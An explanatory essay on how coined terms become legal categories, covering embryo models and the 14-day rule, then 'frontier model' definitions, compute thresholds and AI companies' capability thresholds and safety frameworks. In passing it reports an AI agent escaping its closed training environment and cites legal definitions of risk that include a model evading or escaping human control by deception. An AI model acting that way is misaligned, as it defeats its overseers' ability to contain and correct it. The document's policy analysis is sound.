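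The Council drew partly on a public dialogue with more than two hundred people. Sciencewise's *14-day Rule for Human Embryo Research* (2025) describes how 129 of them, from 21 groups, joined discussions in their communities, and about a hundred others attended a citizens' summit in February and March 2026. They considered keeping the rule, moving it to a new fixed date, or deciding case by case. Most wanted a fixed legal limit but disagreed about where to set it. They also said that research should always stop before an embryo could feel pain.

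The organisers of the dialogue did not ask anyone to vote. The campaign group Right to Life UK concludes in *UK Scientists Want to Kill Unborn Babies With Beating Hearts* (LifeNews, 2026) that the thirty-day proposal has no public mandate. The group is right that the dialogue does not show majority support for thirty days, but the dialogue does not show majority opposition either. The group also objects that the heart would normally have begun to beat by day thirty. A heartbeat doesn't mean that an embryo can feel anything, but many people care about it.

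Right to Life UK relies more heavily on a 2023 HFEA consultation, in which 97 per cent of the members of the public who answered one question (4,429 of 4,563) opposed a change. The question was whether ministers should be able to amend the Act more easily, by regulations, not whether to extend the limit to 28 days. Such regulations could later be used to extend the limit. The respondents had chosen to take part, as the letter-writers of 1983 had. Including organisations and specialists, 4,520 of 5,345 responses were opposed, which means that only 91 of the 782 added responses, about 12 per cent, were against the change. The figures show a wide gap between two groups of people who felt strongly enough to reply, but they are weak evidence of what everyone else thought. PET cites surveys from 2017 and 2022 in which the public seemed open to an extension.

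### Embryo models and what to call them

While this argument went on, scientists began studying early development with embryo models, which are structures grown from stem cells that resemble an embryo but do not come from a fertilised egg. Some models reproduce only part of an embryo. Others include the tissues that would form the placenta and membranes, and in September 2023 a team reported one with most of the known features of a fourteen-day embryo.

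Embryo-like structures made from stem cells have no agreed name. Matthews and colleagues list "artificial embryos", "embryoids", "blastoids", "gastruloids" and "synthetic entities with embryo-like features", or SHEEFs, and use "embryoid" in their own article. Newspapers have preferred "synthetic embryos", while British scientists and officials mostly say "stem cell-based embryo models".

"Synthetic embryo" sounds like an embryo made in an unusual way, so a listener may expect the rules for embryos to apply. "Embryo model" sounds like laboratory equipment. Neither name is false, but each makes one answer to the legal question seem obvious before anyone has examined the structure.

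In Britain the legal question goes back to the cloning case. *'No nameless horrors'* (Fleischer, 2024), a prize-winning student essay on law reform, draws two tests from the judgment. Something is an embryo if it is physically indistinguishable from other embryos and could develop into a human being. Existing embryo models seem to fail both tests. No one has put a human model into a woman's womb, which scientists widely consider unethical, but experiments with comparable animal models suggest that it would not lead to a birth. The HFEA therefore considers that the models fall outside the Act, and the fourteen-day rule does not apply to them.

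A working group organised by PET and Cambridge Reproduction, a research network at the University of Cambridge, published a code of practice in July 2024 to fill the gap. The code recommends that a committee review each project, and it sets no fixed time limit. Researchers propose how long they need to grow an embryo model for their purpose, and the committee decides whether that is justified.

The code is voluntary. Fleischer points out that the Act forbids placing an unauthorised embryo in a woman, but that this ban does not cover a model if a model is not an embryo. A scientist willing to ignore the code could then try to place a model in a woman without breaking this part of the law. Fleischer also finds it absurd that the law regulates models less strictly than the embryonic stem cells from which some of them are made.

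Fleischer's remedy is another statutory category, the "embryo model", defined as a live human embryo model that has not come from fertilisation and is "not intrinsically capable of developing into a human". This would at least bring the models under the HFEA. But she makes the absence of fertilisation part of her definition, even though she warns against defining things by how they are made because of what happened in the cloning case.

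International guidelines have changed their categories too. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research removed the culture of human embryos past fourteen days from its list of prohibited activities, so a specialist committee could consider it where local law and public opinion allowed. It also divided embryo models into "integrated" ones, which include cells like those that support the embryo, and "non-integrated" ones, which do not. It asked for closer oversight of integrated models. The Society dropped that division in 2025 and now asks for oversight of all three-dimensional models. It still prohibits using a human embryo model to start a pregnancy.

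### Australia's decision and the scientists' reply

Unlike Britain's regulator, Australia's treats some embryo models as embryos. Australian law covers an embryo produced by fertilisation or by "any other process that initiates organized development", so it can apply to models, unlike Spanish and German law, which refer to fertilisation. Scientists in Australia who work on such models without a licence, or grow them past the limit, risk prison.

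The same cluster of cells can therefore be an embryo in Melbourne but not in Madrid or London. Emily Jackson, a law professor whom Fleischer quotes, says that regulation "depends haphazardly on the form of words" in laws written before anyone had thought of embryo models. This resembles the complaint about "pre-embryo", except that in the 1980s scientists proposed a new meaning while Parliament was deciding what to permit, whereas regulators are now applying old definitions to embryo models.

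Hitchcock thinks the Australian decision is wrong on the facts. He argues that the models cannot become human beings and that most cannot even develop as far as the primitive streak, which is part of Australia's own definition. He accepts that some models may raise ethical questions, but says this does not make them embryos. He wants an oversight body to deal with those questions directly, and he wants lawmakers to wait until the evidence is clearer.

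Many scientists also say that a limit in days makes no sense for embryo models. Matthews and colleagues explain that models do not pass through each stage in order. A model may resemble a seventeen-day embryo in less than fourteen days, without ever forming a primitive streak. A fourteen-day limit might permit work on a model that resembles an older embryo while stopping work on one that has barely developed.

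This is a strong argument against applying the old limit unchanged. The argument from potential is weaker than it looks, because the law also protects IVF embryos that cannot survive. A fertilised egg with a fatal defect has no more chance of becoming a child than an embryo model does, yet researchers need a licence to use it. British law treats the two differently because only the fertilised egg is, so far, recognisably an embryo.

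That difference is shrinking, because a model is more useful to scientists the more closely it resembles an embryo. Some researchers have proposed a "Turing test" to decide when the difference has gone. To pass, a human model would have to go through the main stages of development reliably, and an equally complex animal model would have to grow into a fetus in an animal's womb. In *What are the morally relevant features of stem-cell-based embryo models?*, Starr (2026) attributes another approach, an ethical framework for research on the models, to Naomi Moris and colleagues. A regulator could use the Turing test to decide when to start calling a model an embryo, but a model that failed it might still have a beating heart or the beginnings of a nervous system, and someone would have to decide whether those mattered.

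## "Frontier model": a coined term that became a legal category

In 2023 AI companies and the British government began calling the most capable AI systems "frontier" models. A little over two years later, California made "frontier model" a legal category. As with "pre-embryo", people adopted the name before they agreed on what it covered.

The phrase "frontier AI" is older than the policy. Nerlich (2023), in *Frontier AI*, searched news archives and found it from 2018 onwards, often in Chinese reports, where it simply meant advanced research. The *Oxford English Dictionary* similarly defines the adjective "frontier" as pioneering or innovative. The phrase became associated with danger in the summer of 2023.

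Jack Stilgoe, a campaigner for responsible AI, complained that October that OpenAI had coined the term and that the British government had let the industry set its agenda. OpenAI did not coin the phrase, but Stilgoe was partly right about its new meaning, which spread through *Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues. Eight of its 24 authors listed an affiliation with an AI company: four with OpenAI, two with Google DeepMind, and one each with Microsoft and Cohere For AI. A ninth had worked on it as a contractor for OpenAI. Most of the others came from universities and think tanks.

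Anderljung and colleagues argued that self-regulation was unlikely to be enough, and they discussed requiring developers to obtain a licence. They also warned that licensing could concentrate power in licensed companies, and that rules written with industry experts could favour industry. It would therefore be unfair to describe their paper as industry lobbying.

Later that month OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum to promote the safe development of such models. In September the British government renamed its Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce, and in November it held an international summit at Bletchley Park on the risks of frontier AI.

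These organisations did not all mean the same thing by "frontier model". Most started from the "foundation model", a model that developers train on broad data and can adapt to many tasks. The table also includes a slightly earlier definition, quoted by Anderljung and colleagues, from a 2023 article by Toby Shevlane and others on testing models for extreme risks.

| Source | What makes a model "frontier" |
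|---|---|
| Shevlane and others, 2023 | It is close to or above the average of the most capable existing models, and differs from other models in scale, design or mix of abilities |
| Anderljung and colleagues, July 2023 | It is a highly capable foundation model that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety |
| Frontier Model Forum, July 2023 | It is a large-scale model that exceeds the capabilities of the most advanced existing models |
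| British government, September 2023 | It is a highly capable foundation model that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety and global security |

The Forum ranked models against each other, whereas the British government asked what a model might do. A model stops being "frontier" in the first sense once better models overtake it, but one that could help someone make a biological weapon stays "frontier" in the second sense however old it is. The two meanings cover the same models only while the newest models are the only dangerous ones.

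Anderljung and colleagues defined "frontier model" by danger. They thought no model then in use was dangerous enough to qualify, but they considered it prudent to assume that the next generation might be. Some of them would have preferred a definition based on how models rank against one another, because regulators could then apply it without first judging how dangerous a model was.

### From a definition to a number

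Anderljung and colleagues admitted that their definition was too imprecise for a law. Developers need to know before they train a model whether the rules will apply, and at that point nobody can test what it can do. An appendix to the paper discusses several solutions:

- **A list of dangerous capabilities.** An expert regulator could revise it as the technology changed, but might keep adding to it until it burdened harmless work.
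- **A comparison with models known to be safe.** The rules would cover any model likely to outperform them. Someone would have to judge whether a new training method made a model riskier.
- **A compute threshold.** The rules would cover any foundation model trained with more than a set amount of computation, "for example, 10^26" operations.

An operation is one step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication, and 10^26 is a 1 followed by 26 zeros. Developers plan the total number of operations in advance because computing is expensive. By the paper's estimate, 10^26 operations would have cost around $100 million or more in 2023, so a company that used that much computation could probably afford to comply with the rules. Models trained with more computation also tend to be more capable. But Anderljung and colleagues found none of these options fully satisfying and did not recommend any of them.

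Less than four months later the same number appeared in President Joe Biden's executive order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The order's regulated category is the "dual-use foundation model", one that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The order gives three examples: helping non-experts to make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control "through means of deception or obfuscation". Anderljung and colleagues had used almost exactly those words, which suggests that whoever drafted the order knew their paper. The order omits their fourth example, persuasive disinformation tailored to individuals.

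Companies had to tell the government about such models and report the results of safety tests. The threshold of 10^26 operations was a stopgap for deciding which models they had to report until the Secretary of Commerce set better criteria. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, but California adopted the same threshold in Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which became law that September. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, whether or not the model is dangerous.

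### The thresholds in law

| Rule | Legal category | Training computation | Revenue test | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | Dual-use foundation model | Above 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | None | Revoked |
| EU AI Act | General-purpose AI model with systemic risk | Above 10^25 | None | In force |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier model | Above 10^26 | Above $500 million a year for the heavier duties | In force |
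| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier model | Above 10^26 | Same as California | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The EU's AI Act calls its category "systemic risk", but much of the test is how a model ranks against other models. Under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's online text of the Act, a model belongs in the category if it has "high impact capabilities". *Recital 111*, on the same site, describes these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

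Under the EU AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have high-impact capabilities. The European Commission can also place a smaller model in the Act's "systemic risk" category, based on factors such as how many people use it and how autonomously it operates. California and New York have no such procedure for models below their compute thresholds.

In both states, every developer of a frontier model must publish basic information about the model and report serious safety incidents, among other duties. "Large frontier developers", whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year, must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The plan must include the company's own thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

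SB 53 was California's second attempt at such a law. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter Bill in 2024 and convened a group of experts. SB 53 was meant to implement their recommendations, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. Anthropic supported the new Bill and several business groups opposed it.

Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* explains that the original Act counted a company as a large developer if it had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. A 2026 amendment replaced this test with California's revenue test, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports, and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

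The change matters most for a well-funded new company with little revenue. If it spends $300 million on training and earns almost nothing, it would have been a large developer under New York's first test but is not one under the second. It would still have to report incidents, but it would not have to publish a plan for preventing them. Revenue is a reasonable measure of whether a company can afford compliance staff, but a poor measure of how dangerous its model is.

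### A worked example

A common rule of thumb gives the computation needed to train a language model:

**training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. Tokens are the words and parts of words in its training text. For each parameter, processing a token takes roughly two operations, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more.

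For a model with 400 billion parameters, or 4 × 10^11, the amount of text decides which rules apply:

| Training tokens | Computation | Above the EU's 10^25? | Above the American states' 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 trillion | 9.6 × 10^24 | No | No |
| 40 trillion | 9.6 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| 45 trillion | 1.08 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

Training reaches the 10^26 threshold at about 41.7 trillion tokens. A model trained on 45 trillion tokens uses an eighth more text than one trained on 40 trillion, and few users would notice the difference, but only the larger run produces a frontier model under California or New York law.

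A model can also pass the threshold after its initial training, because both states count further training by the developer. This includes fine-tuning (extra training for a particular purpose) and reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards. If the developer of the 40-trillion-token model spends another 5 × 10^24 operations on reinforcement learning, the total reaches 1.01 × 10^26 and the model becomes a frontier model.

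The law is less clear when a different company does the extra training. *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them* (Curl, 2025) gives the example of Airbnb, which uses Qwen, a model that the Chinese company Alibaba lets others download and modify. If Airbnb fine-tuned a version of Qwen and had to count Alibaba's computation as well as its own, it might become a large frontier developer. But if only its own computation counted, companies that build products on powerful downloaded models could avoid the law altogether. Alibaba has not disclosed how much computation it used, so neither Airbnb nor a regulator could calculate the total with confidence.

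Curl suggests counting all the computation but limiting the duties to companies with a substantial business in developing AI. This would exclude Airbnb, though officials would have to decide what "substantial" means.

### Which harms count, and who has duties

California put the harms it cared about into a separate definition, of "catastrophic risk". In AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, this is a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than fifty people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of the following:

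- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- escape the control of its developer or user.

The text published by the New York State Legislature has the same list. It adds that a fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as property damage.

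The single-incident requirement excludes harm that builds up gradually. A model that unfairly rejected a hundred thousand people for housing, one at a time, would pose no catastrophic risk in this sense. The EU's definition is wider and, according to the online summary *Systemic Risk (AI Definition)*, includes serious effects on fundamental rights and on society as a whole. Legislators had to decide what kinds of damage justified special duties, because no fact about AI determines which definition is right.

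They also made choices about who would have those duties:

| Left out or treated more lightly | Where | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised models, such as one that designs only proteins | California and New York | A dangerous model may fall outside the law because it has only one use |
| Developers with revenue of $500 million or less | California and New York | They need not publish a safety plan |
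| Universities' academic research | New York | The Act does not apply to it |
| Lawful activity of the federal government | California and New York | Risks from it do not count as catastrophic |

Anderljung and colleagues left out specialised models because they thought narrower laws could deal with them better. The 2023 executive order partly filled this gap by setting a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but neither state copied it.

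California's legislators chose to regulate the leading developers first, and they acknowledged that this left another gap. They wrote in the text of the Act that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law.

### Objections to the word

Gina Helfrich, an AI ethicist, argued in a 2024 article, "The Harms of Terminology", that people should stop using the term "frontier AI". Helfrich's main objections were that "frontier" recalls colonists taking land where other people already lived, and that the term directs attention to hypothetical disasters and away from the harm AI already does.

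Nerlich also connects the word with the myth of the Wild West, but thinks it has become ambiguous, suggesting both innovation and danger. The ambiguity suits developers, because a company that calls its product a frontier model acknowledges that it might be dangerous while advertising it as one of the best in the world. This is close to persuasive definition, since the word has taken on a new meaning but kept its favorable connotation. It is harder to show that the image of colonial conquest has affected any policy.

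Critics had already raised the objection about attention when the British government announced its summit. Stilgoe called the risks on the agenda "mostly imaginary", and he and others held a separate event on issues such as policing, workers' rights and privacy. Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* lists wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and housing discrimination among the existing harms. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) argues that lawmakers should start by describing each harm accurately, because a chatbot for children needs different rules from an algorithm that sets prices.

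"Imaginary" now looks like the wrong word, at least for cyberattacks. By July 2026 the US government had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced hacking abilities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Even a real danger, though, can receive too large a share of attention.

Anderljung and colleagues had answered this in advance by saying that rules for frontier models should be one part of a broader policy, and that governments should deal urgently with the risks of existing systems. In the same year as SB 53, California also passed laws on deepfake pornography and companion chatbots. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts*, by someone who works on AI governance, recommends "frontier AI" for discussing the most advanced models of the moment, but also warns that policy should not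 be limited to them.

The evidence that the word itself distorted policy is therefore mixed. The British government renamed its taskforce and built its summit around frontier risks, but the EU wrote a compute threshold without relying on the word and combined it with a wider view of harm. Critics who think California's list of harms is too short would object equally if the Act called these systems "large models".

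### Objections to computation as a measure

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist and one of the 2023 paper's 24 authors, became a leading critic of compute thresholds a year later. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her 2024 view that "the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing". She concluded that fixed thresholds were shortsighted and likely to fail.

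There are several ways for a capable model to stay below a threshold:

- **Better methods.** Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation.
- **Longer thinking.** A model can work through a problem at length, or produce many answers and choose the best. This computation takes place after training, so the threshold does not count it. The 40-trillion-token model in the example might outperform the 45-trillion-token one if it had more time.
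- **Distillation.** A developer uses a large model to teach a smaller one, which can come close to its teacher's abilities with far less training.
- **Cheap modification.** Fine-tuning usually takes less than one per cent of the original computation, but it can change what a model is able or willing to do.

New York's original Act partly dealt with distillation. According to Mondaq, it covered smaller models with abilities similar to those of a larger model if the computing cost more than $5 million. The definition that replaced it has no such clause.

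A fixed threshold also covers more models over time. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that by the end of 2028, 165 models will have been trained with more than 10^25 operations and 81 with more than 10^26, and that the numbers will rise faster each year. Many of these models will be far less advanced than the leading ones.

The two problems call for opposite remedies. A threshold meant to catch dangerous models should fall as methods improve, because developers will need less computation to build an equally dangerous model, while a threshold meant to catch the leading models should rise as ordinary developers train larger ones. Legislators have to decide whether "frontier" means dangerous or most advanced before they can choose between these remedies, and measuring computation more accurately won't settle that question.

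California has leaned towards reading "frontier" as "most advanced". SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend changes each year so that "frontier model" continues to apply to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance if they are covered, and whether outsiders can check. On its page about the *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the department asked the public for suggestions until June 2026. Its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. Curl writes that the department can update the definition, but the statute only lets it advise the legislature.

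In the EU, the Commission can change the threshold without a new Act, and is instructed to consider better algorithms and more efficient hardware. Neither the EU nor the American states adopted the suggestion by Anderljung and colleagues that a formula could lower a threshold automatically, based on how newer models perform in tests.

The main defence of compute thresholds, *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, calls them "one tool among many". It treats them as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, and would supplement them with tests of what a model can do. The paper also recommends research on "effective compute", a measure that would account for better methods as well as the number of operations.

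This is a good answer to the complaint that computation is an imperfect measure of danger, since later tests can correct a filter's mistakes. It works less well for a dangerous model below the threshold, because nobody may ever test it. The EU can deal with such a model by designating it, but California and New York would have to change their laws.

### The federal threshold of 2026

The US federal government has since used the word "frontier" again, but without a numerical threshold. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, created the category "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models belong in it, using a classified test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Developers may then choose to give the government access to a model for up to thirty days before they release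 it to other trusted partners. The order rules out a compulsory licence.

This avoids Hooker's objection by testing what a model can do, but the test covers only cyberattacks. A model that is useless for hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon might not count as a frontier model under the order, however much it cost to train. The Congressional Research Service adds that the scheme could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part.

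Congress has not passed its own law. The Congressional Research Service describes a discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, that would set out transparency rules and security testing for frontier models, and a separate bill that would require developers to have certain models evaluated before release.

*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reports that officials finished designing the voluntary scheme in August but did not publish it. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that it was still unclear which models the scheme covered. Anyone can look up California's threshold and argue that it is too high, but few people outside the government can do that with the federal one, and those who can mostly work for the companies it applies to. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan,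 2026) reports that large developers had read the rules, while developers of open-source models were largely left out.

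## Capability thresholds in AI companies' safety frameworks

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer says it will apply stronger safeguards. Unlike a compute threshold, which depends on how a company trained a model, it requires someone to test what the model can do. California's law now requires capability thresholds in large developers' safety plans, but they began as a voluntary practice. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon followed.

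A company sets a threshold by naming a danger and describing the level of ability at which the danger would become serious. It then chooses tests and says what it will do if a model reaches that level, such as adding safeguards or withholding the model.

As of May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* included a threshold for models that could significantly help people with "basic technical backgrounds" make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If a model passed this threshold, Anthropic had to protect it better against theft and misuse.

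OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI will not release a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risk, and a model that reaches Critical needs safeguards even during development. One High threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research. A commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, quotes the start of the definition, an impact "equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher" a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024.

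Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for manipulation in September of that year. A model reaches it if people could misuse the model to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations, and this could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm. Google DeepMind then reviews whether its safeguards are adequate before releasing the model.

Five months earlier, OpenAI had done the opposite in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, moving persuasion out of the framework and saying it would handle the risk through other rules, such as limits on political campaigning. The two companies were building similar products and could read the same research, but they disagreed about which dangers belong in such a framework, a question that testing a model cannot settle.

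OpenAI has criteria for choosing which dangers its framework covers. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. Mowshowitz objects that the framework therefore covers only specific dangers that somebody has already named and can measure. Requiring a danger to be measurable is reasonable if the plan is to test for it, but a danger can be hard to measure and still be serious.

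### What companies measure and what they judge

The weapons threshold is the easiest to analyze because its test comes closest to an ordinary experiment. In the usual design, as the Frontier Model Forum describes it, novices try to carry out a simulation of the main steps of a biological attack, some with access to the model and some without. Testers then measure the difference between the two groups' success rates, which people in the field call uplift. This measurement answers only part of each question that the threshold raises.

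| Question | What testers can measure | What someone has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Help compared with what? | How well people do without the model | Whether those people should have a search engine, older AI models or neither |
| Help to whom? | How much volunteers with a given background improve | Which kind of person is most likely to attempt an attack |
| How likely is an attack? | How often volunteers complete a simulated step | How many people would try, and how closely the simulation resembles the real task |
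| How bad would it be? | Very little | How many deaths or how much damage makes a harm severe |
| Has the model crossed the line? | Its test results | Which result is too high, and how much doubt is acceptable |

Whether a model crosses a capability threshold can depend on what it is compared with. For its biological and chemical weapons threshold, OpenAI compares a model with the tools people had in 2021. If the company compared each model with the previous one instead, ten models in a row could each add a little help without any crossing the threshold, although the tenth would be far more useful to an attacker than anything available in 2021.

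Uplift is also a poor guide to risk without an estimate of how many people would attempt an attack. If a model raises the chance that an attempt succeeds from 1 per cent to 2.5 per cent, the expected number of successful attacks rises from 0.1 to 0.25 with ten attempts, and from 10 to 25 with a thousand. The trial would produce the same figure in both cases, and no company can determine the number of would-be attackers by experiment.

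Companies and legislators also disagree about severity. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. California's law sets the threshold for a catastrophe at more than fifty people killed or gravely injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. An attack that killed three hundred people would meet California's threshold but not OpenAI's.

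The companies make these decisions themselves. At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership decides. At Anthropic in 2025, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer had the authority to decide.

### Anthropic's decision of May 2025

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released its Claude Opus 4 model under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), the set of safeguards its policy required for models past the weapons threshold. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 was past the threshold, but said it could not clearly rule this out, which it had done for every earlier model.

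The policy gave Anthropic two ways to release a model. If the model was "sufficiently far away" from the threshold, the existing ASL-2 safeguards were enough. If it had passed the threshold, Anthropic needed to have the ASL-3 safeguards in place and to check that the model did not need stronger ones. Opus 4 was close to the threshold and nobody knew whether it had passed it, so neither description fitted well.

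Part of the evidence was a trial that Anthropic described in the system card, a technical document it published with the model. Participants drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who had only the internet scored 25 per cent on average, while those who also used Opus 4 scored 63 per cent. With Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released the same day, the average was 42 per cent. Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Opus 4 and left Sonnet 4 at ASL-2.

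These scores measure the quality of written plans. Anthropic had to judge how well a good plan predicts a working weapon, and how close to the threshold was too close. It also had to decide whether to require proof that the model was dangerous or proof that it was safe, which probably mattered more than any single test. Anthropic required proof of safety, so it placed Opus 4 under ASL-3, but the same evidence could have led to ASL-2 if the safeguards had depended on proof of danger.

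The new safeguards included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check users' questions and the model's answers and block material that could help someone make a weapon. Anthropic also made it harder to steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. But on 14 May 2025, eight days before the release, Anthropic had stopped requiring ASL-3 security to withstand certain sophisticated insiders, according to the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). Critics complained at the time that the company had weakened the standard just before it had to meet it.

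The decision was still cautious. Anthropic accepted some cost and inconvenience to its customers because of a doubt, though no law required it to.

OpenAI used the same reasoning for a different danger in August 2026. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it announced that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of tests and consultation with experts. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had noted in 2025 that the company had not specified in advance how it would respond to the Critical level, so it was not entirely clear what OpenAI had to do next.

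### The revision of February 2026

Anthropic's original policy also required the company to restrict or withdraw a model if it could not provide the safeguards that model needed and, if necessary, to stop training more capable ones. Anthropic dropped this unilateral commitment to pause on 24 February 2026.

In the new version, the company separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its safety goals are now what it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared" targets, and it will grade itself on them. It also promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining how dangerous its models are and where its safeguards fall short of its recommendations for the industry.

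In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave its reasons at some length:

- **The thresholds were ambiguous.** Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But those tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial had not settled the matter either, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.
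- **Governments had not acted.** Anthropic had hoped that when a model reached a threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act too. Federal policy had instead moved towards competitiveness and growth.
- **The higher levels might be impossible for one company.** ASL-3 had been affordable. But Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security able to stop the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

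Anthropic added that it could have defined the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would betray the policy's purpose. This counts in its favour, since outsiders would have found a quiet redefinition harder to notice than an open retreat.

The obvious objection is that a promise to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the company. Anthropic kept the commitment while it was easy to keep and gave it up, in its own words, "before we reach these higher levels". The second and third reasons explain why pausing alone would badly hurt the company and might achieve little if competitors carried on, but they do not suggest that the models had become less dangerous. Anthropic also treated ambiguity about a threshold as a reason to add safeguards in May 2025, then as part of the case for a weaker commitment in February 2026. Anthropic can reply that it still adds safeguards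 when in doubt, and that ambiguity mainly weakened its case for asking others to do the same.

The criticism grew in November 2026, as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish news summary, reports that the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, and its chair Max Tegmark condemned the company for racing towards AI that can build itself. The summary also reports, citing the *Financial Times*, that Anthropic had activated part of its policy.

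Anthropic's policy page (2026) lists four further versions of its safety framework, the last effective from 8 July 2026. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, explains changes to two thresholds, one for AI that automates AI research and one for novel biological and chemical weapons. In April 2026, Google DeepMind added a new kind of threshold, the "tracked capability level", alongside its existing critical capability levels.

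A company can have good reasons to revise a threshold, since tests become outdated and the company may learn more about a danger. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an early comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found a procedure for updates in all twelve of the policies it covered, but conditions for halting development in only eight. The difficulty is that a company revising a threshold usually already has a model approaching it, and knows what it would have to give up if the model crossed it.

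Both companies have nevertheless held models back since February. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped from its closed training environment. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic stopped the general release of new advanced models in November so that safety measures could catch up. A company can therefore pause without having promised to, and it can resume whenever it likes.

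### Limits measured by perplexity

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed that companies agree on limits to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* sets out two principles: there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and companies should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each threshold (quoted in Downes 2026). Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future.

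The suggested measure came from OpenAI's chief scientist. A week earlier, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) had argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, and had published OpenAI's figures, though companies normally keep such figures secret.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If *pᵢ* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came, then over *N* tokens

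**loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)**

**perplexity = e^loss**

Suppose a model gave the right tokens in a three-token text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The loss is (0.69 + 1.39 + 2.08) / 3, or about 1.39. The perplexity is 4, which means that on average the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity.

Companies take this measurement after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast amount of text. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model learns to solve problems, write code and behave as an assistant. Anthropic's chief science officer replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own curve, but objected to using the measure as a limit because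 it leaves out everything a model learns in the second stage.

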